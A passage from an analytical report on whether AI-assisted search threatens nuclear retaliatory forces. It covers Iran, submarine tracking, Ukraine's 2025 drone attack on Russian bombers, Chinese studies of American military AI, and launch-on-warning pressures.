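Hoffmann credits the success in finding Iranian launchers to drones that could fly over Iran almost unopposed, to prewar intelligence about bases and the roads out of them, and to Iran's decision to keep its missiles in large bunkers, where drones could wait for them to come out. In 2025 Israel also had agents on the ground. The reported Israeli uses of AI in 2026 concern tasks other than finding launchers. In Ynet's *The first AI war*, algorithms analyse traffic-camera footage from Tehran to follow the bodyguards of senior officials,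 and in Ynet's *The bots struck at dawn* they predict where Iranian missiles will land. Software that can follow a bodyguard's car through a city might also help follow a launcher, because the tasks are similar. But that is an inference, and the software in Tehran relied on existing cameras that could be hacked, while a mountain road may have none.

AI was still limited by the intelligence it relied on. On the first day of the war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), news reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not published its findings. Because a school does not move, the error could have come from records that were years old, whereas information about a mobile launcher can be wrong after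 ten minutes.

O'Connor writes that by July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in November. Software can quickly produce a long list of targets, but only from what the attackers have found.

#### What Iran cannot show

Iran had no nuclear weapons, so its attackers did not risk nuclear retaliation if they missed some of its missiles. Israel's Ministry of Defense says its defences intercepted 86 percent of the ballistic missiles fired at Israeli territory in June 2025 (*Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced Systems Performance in Operation Rising Lion*). That is a good result against conventional warheads, but if Iran had fired ten nuclear missiles and each had the same chance of getting through, there would have been a 78 percent chance that at least one did.

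Iran had also lost control of its airspace. The slow drones that did much of the hunting for launchers would not last long over Russia. Writers disagree about how safe the drones were even over Iran. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* says the United States had full air supremacy. *Square Peg in a Round Hole* says Iranian defences were a credible threat to slow, low-flying aircraft, and that there were far too few drones to watch more than a small part of the country.

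Iranian crews exposed themselves each time they came out to fire, whereas a nuclear force might fire only once and could stay hidden until then. The attackers also had weeks to look for launchers they had missed, but an attack meant to prevent nuclear retaliation has to succeed within hours, or even minutes.

On the other hand, the United States and Israel fought with conventional weapons and saved some of their best bombs for other wars. A government that believed it faced a nuclear attack would hold back much less.

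### Submarines

Seawater blocks light and most radio waves, so navies search for submarines mainly by listening. They have much more space to cover than an army looking for launchers, because submarines don't have to follow roads. A submarine moving at only 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 180,000 square kilometres a day after the searcher lost contact.

The best published evidence that a search can succeed comes from the Cold War, and Long and Green describe it in detail. Early Soviet missile submarines had to sail into the Atlantic through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to bring the United States within range. The United States had laid a network of underwater microphones called SOSUS, which used a layer of deep water where sound bends back and forth and so travels hundreds of miles with little loss. SOSUS gave only a rough position, which American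 submarines and aircraft then used to find the Soviet boat. They sometimes followed one for its entire patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the boats they were following.

The Soviet Union responded in the 1970s with submarine missiles that could reach the United States from waters near the Soviet coast, where its navy could protect the submarines and the sea was too shallow for SOSUS to work well. The US Navy adapted with ships towing long lines of microphones, sensors it could lay quickly and, reportedly, taps on Soviet undersea cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that the US Navy could identify each Soviet submarine and knew whether it was in port or at sea. He felt "very comfortable" that the US Navy could do "something quite serious" to the missile submarines at short notice. Long wrote in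 2026 that American dominance under the sea began to erode at the very end of the Cold War, and only modestly.

The United States did all this without modern AI and with people in charge at every step. Every human-control pledge would have permitted it.

There is much less evidence about the present. AI could plausibly help pick out a faint, repeated sound from thousands of hours of ocean noise, or compare signals from many microphones at once, but it cannot make a quiet submarine louder or put microphones where a navy has none. Bracken lists submarines among the targets that AI and other technologies can now track, but illustrates this with the insurers' cars, which carry a phone and GPS, whereas a submerged submarine broadcasts neither signal. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Govind Pimpale argues only that AI-assisted research could make it practical to detect nuclear submarines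 with systems that are now too expensive or slow to deploy. Neither claim is evidence that any navy can currently find another's whole submarine fleet.

The danger also depends on the size of the fleet. Britain and France each normally keep at least one missile submarine at sea. If only one boat was at sea, an attacker that found it and knew which ports held the others could threaten most or all of the country's deterrent. Against the United States, the attacker would have to find several boats at once.

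### Whether AI will end secure retaliation

Lieber and Press hold that concealment is losing its value much as hardening did. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber attributes this to "a revolution in remote sensing" and concludes that protecting arsenals is now far harder than it used to be. Bracken expects AI to spread unavoidably from conventional war into nuclear forces and strategy. His earlier FPRI report, *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), stresses the influence of what it calls exemplars, cases where a technology works once, perhaps on a small scale, and changes what people think is feasible. By that reasoning, the strikes on Iranian launchers matter despite their limits, because every military has now seen videos of them.

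In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale argues that a future threat could come from one country gaining a large lead in AI. That country could develop and build military systems much faster than its rival, including large numbers of surveillance satellites, better missile guidance and defences in space. Cloud cover and gaps in imagery would then be less of a problem than they are today. This is plausible because AI systems already do a growing share of research in the leading laboratories, but building and launching thousands of satellites would still take time that the rival could use.

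In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (Rodriguez, 2026), Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Lalwani, a former White House technology official, consider the same danger and conclude that AI probably will not end nuclear deterrence. Much of the case for their view rests on how close to perfect the attacker has to be. To have even a 50 percent chance of destroying all of 100 launchers, an attacker would need a 99.3 percent chance of destroying each one, if the chances are independent. The attacker could not rehearse the attack, and its software would have learned from peacetime behaviour, with very few examples of a nuclear force trying to survive a war.

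The record of countermeasures also suggests that hidden launchers can survive. In the Second World War the Allies found 96 large German launch sites in France and bombed them so effectively that the Germans used no more than two. The Germans then switched to small, camouflaged sites, and further bombing had no marked effect on the scale of their attacks. Iraq relied on decoys and cloud, and Iran on tunnels. But countermeasures have drawbacks. A tunnel protects a launcher but lets the attacker know where to wait for it, and a crew that stays off the radio may never receive its orders.

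Much of the dispute depends on what an attacker hopes to achieve. In peacetime, a leader would have to be reckless to start a nuclear war with 10 or 20 enemy launchers likely to survive. The sceptics are right that AI is nowhere near removing that risk against a large, well-defended force. But if a leader already believes that the other side is about to fire, destroying 70 percent of its missiles might save millions of lives. The American standard of 50 to 75 percent in the 1980s makes sense for that purpose. AI could make such an attack more tempting long before it made retaliation impossible.

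Technology for finding hidden missiles could make a crisis more dangerous even if it doesn't work very well. Long and Green suggest that a government that sees its rival spending heavily on finding missiles will wonder why the rival would do that if it thought an attack was hopeless. In a crisis, that government may disperse its launchers or give its officers more freedom to fire. The rival would see the launchers move and might think the government was preparing to attack.

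The danger is greatest for nuclear-armed states with few launchers and weak air defences. Long and Green group Pakistan and North Korea with Iran as places where American drones could follow missiles on patrol. Russia is less vulnerable because it has a much larger arsenal and better defences. A state can offset its rivals' better tracking by building more weapons, as FPRI's 2020 report points out, but this is expensive and gives those rivals a reason to do the same.

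## Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russia's nuclear-capable bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine destroyed about a dozen Russian military aircraft on the ground, mostly nuclear-capable bombers. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) launched small drones from trucks near the bases in an attack it named Operation Spider's Web. Unlike Iran's launchers, which carried conventional missiles, these bombers belonged to a nuclear-armed state. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and had signed neither the P5 statement nor the NPT working paper.

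### Trucks, cabins and drones

The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) set up a logistics company in Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, and rented offices and warehouses near the local branch of Russia's security service. It bought five trucks and hired drivers, who hauled ordinary cargo to make the company look genuine, according to the SBU's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis*. Ukrainian agents also smuggled in 150 drones and the wooden cabins that would hide them. The cabins had solar panels and batteries to keep the drones charged in case the attack came in winter. The agents left Russia before the trucks set out for the airfields.

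The drivers apparently did not know what they were carrying. After they parked at filling stations and roadside stops near the bases, the cabin roofs opened by remote control and 117 drones flew out, as Kateryna Bondar describes in CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. The drones started so close to their targets that Russian air defences had no time to react. Each carried 1.6 kilograms of a mixture designed to burn through an aircraft's skin and explode inside. Bondar puts the price of a drone at $600 to $1,000, so all 117 cost at most $117,000, though the 18 months of preparation must have cost much more.

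The drones attacked four bases. Dyagilevo and Ivanovo are within about 700 kilometres of Ukraine, Olenya is about 1,900 kilometres away in the Arctic, and Belaya is more than 4,000 kilometres away in Siberia. According to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), the SBU also planned to attack a fifth base, Ukrainka in the Far East, but the munitions exploded on the way. The 33 drones that never took off would be roughly one truckload, which fits that account.

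### Counting the aircraft

The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) said in *SSU carries out historic special operation in russia's rear* that it had hit 41 aircraft, including 34 percent of the cruise missile carriers at Russia's main airfields. Three days later, the SBU said most of them were beyond repair. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said about half were beyond repair, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.

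American officials thought that the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed around 10 of them (Reuters' *Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025)). A NATO official estimated that the drones had destroyed 10 to 13 aircraft and damaged another 40 (Novaya Gazeta Europe's *NATO says Ukrainian drone operation destroyed 10 to 13 Russian planes* (2025)).

Janes compared the attack videos with satellite images from before and after, and counted 12 aircraft destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged. The 12 were seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and an An-12 transport plane. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, gives the same list and places all the losses at Belaya and Olenya. This is the best-supported count, although it may be slightly low. At Olenya, an early image seemed to show four wrecks, but sharper images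 showed burn marks from five (TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault*). Satellite images can also miss shrapnel damage, as TWZ's *Latest On Russian Aircraft Loss Assessments From Ukrainian Drone Strikes* (2025) notes about an image of Dyagilevo with no obvious damage. In August the Kyiv Independent's *'We went to hell and back to achieve this result'* gave a range of 13 to 21 heavy bombers destroyed.

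The 34 percent figure is much harder to support. Russia had about 126 long-range bombers, according to Masao Dahlgren and Lachlan MacKenzie in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*. Eleven destroyed bombers are just under 9 percent of that, close to a German general's estimate that 10 percent were damaged (StratNews Global's *Germany says Ukrainian strike damaged 10% of Russia’s strategic bombers*). The share of usable bombers lost was probably higher, because many Russian bombers cannot fly. The Polish research institute OSW reports that the aircraft at Olenya were fully operational, while those at Belaya were in varying condition.

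### Evidence of AI

The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) describes a fairly modest role for AI. In *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’*, it says some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a preplanned route. The warhead went off automatically when the drone reached its target, which may mean only that it had a contact fuse.

The published videos support the part about navigation. Janes identified the control software as a program for ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that can fly a drone through a series of preset points, and the screen shows it doing so. An autopilot can follow such a route without recognizing any objects, so "AI" may overstate what the software did. Janes thinks operators probably took manual control for the final approach.

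The evidence that AI recognized the bombers is weaker. GIPI's *Ukraine Trained AI for Its ‘Spiders Web’ Airfield Drone Attacks*, a repost of a Kyiv Post article, connects the attack to a military blogger's earlier claim that Ukraine was training AI on pictures of museum aircraft. Bondar thinks it likely that such pictures trained software to pick out weak points such as fuel tanks and missile mountings. The SBU published photographs with weak points marked, and its videos show drones hitting them. But a pilot who had studied the photographs could have done the same, and Bondar acknowledges that there is "no public confirmation" of autonomous strikes with AI.

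Other analysts state as fact that AI guided the drones. Dahlgren and MacKenzie of CSIS write that the drones "independently located and struck targets", and OSW also reports AI guidance. The SBU's own account suggests that human operators directed the attacks. Its head, Vasyl Maliuk, said that he gave each of his best operators a specific aircraft to attack, according to Online.UA's *The SSU shared new details of the unique special operation "Web"*.

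The technology of the time also makes full autonomy doubtful. The day after the attack, Stepanenko (2025) reported in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that neither side had yet used AI drones at scale. One Ukrainian manufacturer described cameras on small drones that could not recognize a target 500 metres away, and difficulty following moving targets. A parked bomber is a much easier target because it is huge and stationary, and Stepanenko expected aircraft to be among the first targets for AI drones. Image recognition may therefore have helped some pilots, but on the published evidence, people chose the targets and probably flew most of the drones into them.

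### A deterrent weakened without nuclear weapons

A bomber destroyed on its airfield is lost to a country's nuclear force, whatever destroyed it. A Tu-95MS can carry up to 16 cruise missiles, and Russia cannot easily replace one because the type went out of production long ago. Ukraine had already attacked another part of Russia's nuclear deterrent in May 2024, when it sent drones against early-warning radars that detect incoming nuclear missiles.

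The damage to Russia's ability to retaliate was small, however. Only the seven Tu-95MS bombers belonged to the strategic nuclear force, which had about 65 bombers. Dahlgren and MacKenzie estimate that 586 of Russia's 2,832 strategic warheads were assigned to that bomber force, or about nine per aircraft. On that average, Russia lost the aircraft for 63 warheads, a little over 2 percent of the total. It probably lost no warheads. In Meduza's *Untangling Operation ‘Spiderweb’* (2025), Pavel Podvig, who directs the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, explains that Russian bombers do not carry live nuclear weapons even on patrol. He says that bombers play "at best a supporting role" in retaliation, which depends on missiles on land and in submarines, and Ukraine did not attack those missiles.

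Bombers in the open are also the easiest part of a deterrent to attack. Their chance of being found (*f* in the survivor arithmetic) is close to 1, whereas a mobile launcher can keep it low by moving. Podvig thinks the SBU needed no American intelligence, since "a person sitting on a hill with binoculars" could have confirmed that the aircraft were there. He says that New START, the treaty that then limited American and Russian strategic forces, did not oblige Russia to leave them in view, despite online claims that it did, so Russia could have put them in hangars. A silo would have been a much harder target, because a 1.6-kilogram charge would not have got through its lid.

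Ukraine also had a non-nuclear reason to attack these aircraft, because Russia was using them to bomb Ukrainian cities. One of the SBU's videos shows a drone passing under a cruise missile mounted on a Tu-95MS, and the NATO official said the destroyed aircraft had fired more than 3,000 cruise missiles at Ukraine. The attack therefore shows that if a country uses part of its deterrent in a conventional war, it can lose that part in the same war. It does not show that a state would dare to strike weapons that its enemy keeps only for nuclear retaliation.

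### The same attack by a signatory

Suppose the United States had sent the drones instead of Ukraine. A US attack of this kind is conceivable. Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council suggests that advanced conventional weapons, perhaps including drones, could help the United States threaten China's growing nuclear arsenal without building as many nuclear weapons of its own.

The NPT working paper's clause on "informing and executing" and the Lima affirmation both concern decisions about using nuclear weapons. If an American president had ordered this attack, neither pledge would have applied, because the president would not have been deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. This would be true even if the drones had chosen every target themselves.

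The General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 six months after the attack, and it would have made no difference either. Ukraine says it hit planes used for nuclear command, but the resolution concerns only a state's control of its own systems.

The understanding that Scott Bessent described in November 2026 covers conventional attacks, but by the SBU's account the operation would have satisfied it, because Zelensky personally supervised the attack and each operator had a target. The hardest case is a drone that lost its signal. If people had planned its route and picked the aircraft it attacked, humans were involved in the decision. If the drone found its own target, it might have breached Bessent's strictest version, which refers to "any military decisions". A better radio link would have fixed this problem without saving any of the bombers.

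An American attack on Russia would have contradicted the five leaders' wish to avoid war between nuclear-weapon states, whether or not the attackers used computers. To protect the bombers, an agreement would have to restrict what a state may attack, as some treaties on nuclear sites do.

### Russian doctrine and the response from Moscow

Russia had a written policy on such attacks. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) includes bombers in the nuclear deterrence forces. Under paragraph 19, the conditions that make nuclear use possible include an attack on critically important state or military infrastructure, "the disablement of which would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". That condition entered formal policy in 2020 (Arms Control Association, *Russia Releases Nuclear Deterrence Policy*), and Russia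 kept it in its November 2024 revision (Jamestown Foundation, *Russia Updates Nuclear Doctrine, Lowering Threshold for Use of Nuclear Weapons*).

Dahlgren and MacKenzie think the attack met this condition. Podvig disagrees, because the attack threatened neither Russia's sovereignty nor its ability to retaliate. Podvig's reading is closer to the text. The condition covers only attacks that would disrupt a nuclear response, and Russia could still have responded with thousands of warheads that day. Another condition covers a massive launch of drones and other aircraft that cross the Russian border. Ukraine's drones crossed it as cargo and took off inside Russia, so on a literal reading that condition did not apply either.

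Under paragraph 11 of its nuclear doctrine, Russia treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack, which gives it a reason to look for American involvement in Ukraine's operation. Under paragraph 20, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, so if Vladimir Putin had responded to the drones with a nuclear strike, he would have fully complied with the principle of human control.

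Moscow reacted mildly in public. The defence ministry said it had repelled most of the attacks but admitted that several aircraft had caught fire in the Murmansk and Irkutsk regions, DW reports. Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov urged Washington and London to help stop further escalation, and the foreign ministry's spokesperson accused the West of supporting the attack. Putin told Donald Trump that he would have to respond (Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine struck fewer Russian bombers during Operation Spiderweb than estimated*). Kirill Dmitriev, the head of Russia's sovereign wealth fund, made the most alarming remarks, calling the bombers nuclear assets and saying that attacking them made a third world war more likely, according to the National Security Journal. Dahlgren and MacKenzie, writing soon afterwards, saw no public sign of a change in Russia's nuclear posture.

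They find that Russia reacts more angrily when it thinks the West was involved. Moscow said little when Ukraine destroyed nuclear-capable bombers with its own drones in 2023. It was much angrier after the radar attacks of May 2024, when it thought the West had helped. When Ukraine fired Western missiles into Russia that November, Russia fired a nuclear-capable missile at Ukraine. If they are right, Russia's reaction depends more on who it thinks helped than on what the attack destroyed, and it could have reacted very differently to an American attack of the same size.

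### Whether the attack raised the nuclear risk

Massa sees the episode as evidence that analysts exaggerate the danger of nuclear escalation from conventional attacks. Ukraine did almost exactly what Russia's doctrine seemed to warn against, but Russia did not use a nuclear weapon. Massa makes an exception for attacks that threaten to destroy a large part of a state's arsenal.

That exception covers the attacks that would most affect a state's ability to launch a second strike. Russia's reaction to losing enough aircraft to carry 2 percent of its strategic warheads is very weak evidence of how it would react to losing half its missile submarines.

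Gough (2025), in *Beyond borders, Below Thresholds*, worries that the same restraint may lead Ukraine to conclude that it can also attack missile bases or submarine ports, which are central to Russia's second-strike capability. Nobody knows where Russia's real limit lies. In February 2025, a workshop of about 15 specialists estimated a 23 percent chance that Ukraine would deliberately damage a Russian nuclear-capable missile or launch platform by the end of 2026, the highest figure for any nuclear or radiological scenario they considered. Gough also notes that the first reports of damage gave more than double the true figure. A leader who believed such a report about missile submarines might feel pressed to escalate before anyone could correct it.

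Massa and Gough both accept that a big enough attack could lead to nuclear use. They differ mainly over how reassuring it is that a small attack did not. Gough's caution seems wiser, because a government that misjudges the threshold for nuclear use may be unable to correct its mistake.

In *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, published in Foreign Affairs, the former American arms control negotiator Rose Gottemoeller writes that Moscow had long insisted a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response, but that this warning did not stop Kyiv. She concludes that states may come to rely less on threats of retaliation and more on making an attack look futile.

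Russia has since tried to put its bombers out of Ukraine's reach, with mixed results. In July 2026 the SBU said its drones had flown 800 kilometres to destroy another Tu-95 at the Engels base (Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Ukraine Says SBU Destroyed Tu-95 Bomber 800 km Inside Russia*). By December only 24 of 55 Tu-95s were active, 22 of them about 6,000 kilometres from Ukraine, according to an open-source count reported by Zoria (2026), in *More Russian Tu-95s sit idle than Ukraine destroyed*. Most of the rest were idle rather than destroyed, so age and poor maintenance may have taken more bombers out of service than Ukraine's attacks have. In November Russia had gathered 47 strategic bombers at Ukrainka, the base that the SBU's fifth truck never reached, according to 15min's *Rusija pirmą kartą į Tolimuosius Rytus perkėlė visus strateginius bombonešius*. They are much harder for Ukraine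 to attack there, but a single nuclear warhead could destroy most of the fleet because so many bombers are at one airfield.

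## What Chinese military researchers fear from American AI

In Lima, the United States and China agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That should reassure a Chinese official who fears that an American machine will start a war. But Chinese researchers who write about AI and nuclear weapons also fear that American officers will use AI to find China's missiles, and that a president could then order an attack without expecting much retaliation. The Lima agreement allows this because the president would still be making the decision.

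### The New York Times review

Chris Buckley, chief China correspondent of the New York Times, found in a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies that researchers fear AI will help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster, leaving China too few to hit back with. The newspaper published the review on 23 November 2026, four days after the Shenzhen summit. Buckley read the studies and spoke to experts and former American officials (Stanciuc, 2026, *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*). The studies were by both civilian and military researchers (Noude, 2026, *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*).

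Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing write that the United States could shorten its nuclear decisions from "the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less" by building AI and other technologies into its decision systems. These figures are for American decisions, although the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan describes them as the time left for decisions in any nuclear crisis. The time Chinese leaders would have depends mainly on how soon they detect an attack and how long the missiles take to arrive.

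Even if the claim is right, faster decisions would help a long-range missile attack much less than an attack by an armed drone already overhead. A missile might need 30 minutes to reach a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour. If the decision takes 15 minutes, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres when the missile lands. A 90-second decision cuts the circle to about 1,400 square kilometres, which is still far too large for one warhead. For the drone, the faster decision would cut the distance the launcher could travel before the decision is made from 10 kilometres to one.

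Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the Times that Beijing thinks AI will make it much harder for its missiles to survive. According to Al Bayan's summary, Brown also said Washington might become able to strike the missiles as soon as it saw them move. That would seriously threaten mobile launchers, which have to leave their garages to be safe.

### The arguments in the Chinese studies

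Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), two civilian scholars in Shanghai, expect American military AI to make China's missile bases and missile submarines easier to find and destroy, and to improve American defences against any missiles that survive. They argue that together these changes would give the United States a stronger motive to strike first.

Much of the Chinese researchers' evidence is American. They cite Long and Green on using stealthy drones and hidden sensors to map the movements of mobile missiles, and a 2018 Reuters report on a secret Pentagon program that used AI to look for hidden nuclear missiles. They also mention a University of Missouri team that trained software to spot suspected Chinese air-defence sites in satellite images, though such sites are much easier to find than a moving launcher. Ding and Jiang's version of the 90-second claim is that a team at Carnegie Mellon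 University cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. They took it from a 2020 issue of an American aviation magazine.

In August 2018 Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University wrote that AI can be dangerous just by making retaliation less credible, even if retaliation remains possible. They thought American work on tracking mobile launchers was already worrying China and Russia, and that governments might have to choose between attacking too early and losing the war. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, summarizes their report and notes that Chinese studies of this kind draw on Western ones. Experts convened by the American research organization RAND had raised a similar concern four months before Chen and Zhu, according to Government Executive's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018).

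Chen and Zhu suggested that a threatened state could protect itself by strengthening its silos, attacking the enemy's sensors or deceiving its software. They also thought better reconnaissance might help governments that distrust each other by giving them more reliable information. Two other Chinese scholars, Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024), have a concern that has little to do with finding missiles. They expect AI to weaken nuclear deterrence because it spreads easily and is hard to trace to its source.

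### What the studies show about policy

Noude notes that the Times review does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles and contains no official statement from Beijing. The review also cannot show how common the fear is among Chinese officers in general, since people who write about AI and nuclear weapons probably take the subject more seriously than those who don't.

Such studies may not represent Chinese policy. In *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, Cheng (2025) cites one specialist who warns that Chinese military texts do not necessarily reflect the leaders' views, and another who doubts that nuclear experts have much influence under Xi. But China restricts what people may publish about nuclear weapons, so Cheng thinks the leadership may find the published views at least tolerable.

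The researchers may also be wrong about American capabilities. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Chinese experts had overestimated American military AI, sometimes by relying on outdated or inaccurate projections. It compares their concern to the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief around 1960 that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. The United States built many missiles in those years, so even an exaggerated fear can drive a build-up.

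The best official evidence is a November 2025 white paper on arms control, in which the Chinese government describes efforts to improve early warning, command and control, rapid response and the ability of its missiles to get through defences, and says that its nuclear forces must be able to survive. A government would want all of these whether it feared for its deterrent or had more aggressive aims, so the white paper is not enough to tell which is true of China.

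### How much of China's force would survive

*China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) gives an estimate of about 620 Chinese nuclear warheads, up from about 290 in 2019, when most were on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gave an estimate of about 600 in July. The United States and Russia each have around 1,800 warheads deployed. Since 2020 China has built some 320 silos for intercontinental missiles in three desert fields. American intelligence agencies believe that a third of the silos at the new bases contain missiles, according to Liang (2026).

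In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu Riqiang of Renmin University in Beijing used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to test China's ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010. That ability was "far from assured" in every case. All three cases predate the silos and Maven, so the results describe the weakness China started from, not its position today. The CSIS estimate of at most 22 surviving mobile launchers in the 2030s suggests that China's mobile force could remain vulnerable.

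Wu infers that China feels able to deter an attack even with very little certainty that it could retaliate. In an earlier article, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu explains that China relies on "first strike uncertainty", keeping an attacker from being confident that it could destroy all its missiles. Suppose China had 20 missiles that could reach the United States, and an attack had a 90 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one survived would be 88 percent, enough to worry an American president. But if better tracking raised the chance of destroying each missile to 99 percent, the chance that at least one survived would fall to 18 percent.

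A small force that relies on the attacker's doubts is therefore very sensitive to improvements in search. Building more missiles restores much of the doubt. With 100 missiles instead of 20, and the same 99 percent chance of losing each, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one survives.

### More missiles, and faster launches

Anyone with satellite pictures can find the silos, so they help mainly by using up the attacker's warheads. Lieber and Press estimated that one warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying a silo. At that rate, an attacker that fired one warhead at each of 320 silos would leave about 32 intact. Firing two at each would leave about three, but would take 640 warheads, more than a third of the American deployed arsenal. The attacker must hit empty silos too unless it can tell which ones contain missiles. Years of satellite images might show which silos crews had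 loaded, so AI that analyzed them could help the attacker even against fixed targets.

China is also relying more on submarines. On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile, which Kristensen and colleagues believe was a JL-2, more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. A missile with that range, fired from near China, can hit Alaska or Hawaii but not the rest of the United States. The Pentagon believes that China's submarines now carry the longer-range JL-3. Zhang thinks the submarine force still has limits, and Ding and Jiang fear that AI will help the United States find the submarines as well.

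The response that matters most for human control is launch on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors detect incoming missiles, before any land. The Pentagon says China has begun building this capability. Cheng judges that China is probably adopting this posture, though it is unclear how much checking it will require or how much authority it will give subordinates. Gorgoń (2026), in *Launch on warning*, argues that China's sensors and command chain reveal more about its changing doctrine than its number of warheads does. Silos make far more sense under this policy because their missiles can be launched before incoming warheads hit them.

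### How vulnerability shortens the decision

A leader whose missiles can survive an attack can wait for the warheads to land, find out who fired them, and take hours or days to decide what to do. If the missiles are unlikely to survive, waiting may mean losing them, so the leader has to decide before the warheads land.

Suppose an American missile takes 30 minutes to reach a Chinese silo. Sensors and analysts need five minutes to detect and confirm the attack, officers need five to reach the leader and explain it, and crews need ten to receive the order and launch. That leaves the leader ten minutes to decide. If the attack comes from a submarine closer to China and takes 15 minutes, the leader has no time to decide, because the other steps take 20.

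The government can recover some of that time by keeping more missiles ready to fire, by letting software confirm the warning, or by authorizing commanders to launch if they lose contact with the capital. Software that confirms warnings replaces analysts' judgment, and advance authorization takes the final decision away from the leader. Chinese analysts have also observed that AI could help an enemy find and exploit weaknesses in nuclear systems, according to the Jamestown Foundation. A leader who expects a cyberattack to cut off contact with the missile crews has another reason to order a launch early. American and Chinese experts warned in September that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

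Officers with less time to check a warning also make more mistakes. Suppose China's warning system produces one serious false alarm every ten years, and officers would catch the error 99 percent of the time if they had an hour to check, but only 90 percent of the time if they had ten minutes. Over 30 years, the chance that they mistake at least one false alarm for a real attack would rise from about 3 percent to 27 percent. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but launching on a false alarm would break that promise by accident. *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015) even classes launch on warning as a first-use posture.

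A human would still give the order in all of these cases except perhaps the last resort of an automatic launch, so China would comply with the Lima sentence. But that person would have very little information beyond the software's output. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told the Times that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will shape all the information leaders use to make them.

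Ding and Jiang make the same argument about the United States. They acknowledge its promise to keep a human in the loop, but expect the human to rely on the machine's judgment because leaders will have very little time and people tend to trust machines too much. They cite operators of Lavender, an Israeli system for selecting targets in Gaza, who said they did little more than approve its choices. The same pressures would affect a Chinese leader facing a warning of American missiles.

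The human-control pledges let each state search for the other's missiles, and this gap can weaken human control itself. A state that fears losing its missiles has a reason to give its leader less time to decide and its software a larger role.

A threatened state does not have to respond this way. It could build more mobile launchers, improve its communications and still plan to wait for an attack to land. Better sensors can also give leaders more time, which is one reason Ding and Jiang want AI in China's early-warning system. Wu (2022), in *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, considers it extremely unlikely that a major conventional war between the two countries would become nuclear by accident, even accounting for the pressure to use missiles before losing them. But Wu says both sides must plan and fight with restraint to keep the risk low. The United States would abandon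 that restraint if it attacked China's launchers with conventional weapons, and a Chinese move to launch on warning could make Wu's estimate too optimistic.

### China's own military AI

China is developing many of the same technologies. Some of the studies in the Times review concern the Rocket Force, which controls most of China's nuclear missiles, and examine how AI could help missiles evade American defences. Saalman, who surveyed technical, industry and media reports, also found AI in Chinese early-warning radars and in the guidance of the DF-26, a missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. Two Chinese military institutes warned this year that AI could amplify false data. Their concern is compatible with Ding and Jiang's hopes for early warning, because the same software can recognize a real attack sooner and spread an error faster.

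Ding and Jiang want China to be able to weaken an opponent's nuclear surveillance, command systems and strike forces as well, which would be counterforce. They list anti-submarine warfare among China's relevant advances, citing research on radar that detects tiny movements of the sea surface caused by underwater sound. If a Chinese drone ever used such a radar to find an American missile submarine, the Lima sentence would not protect the submarine either.

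It is hard to tell how much of this works. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a CSET paper, reports that Chinese engineers lack data and computing power and that many service members lack the technical skills to use AI. It draws on 59 articles about such problems by Chinese officers, engineers and academics. American export controls on advanced chips make the shortage of computing power worse.

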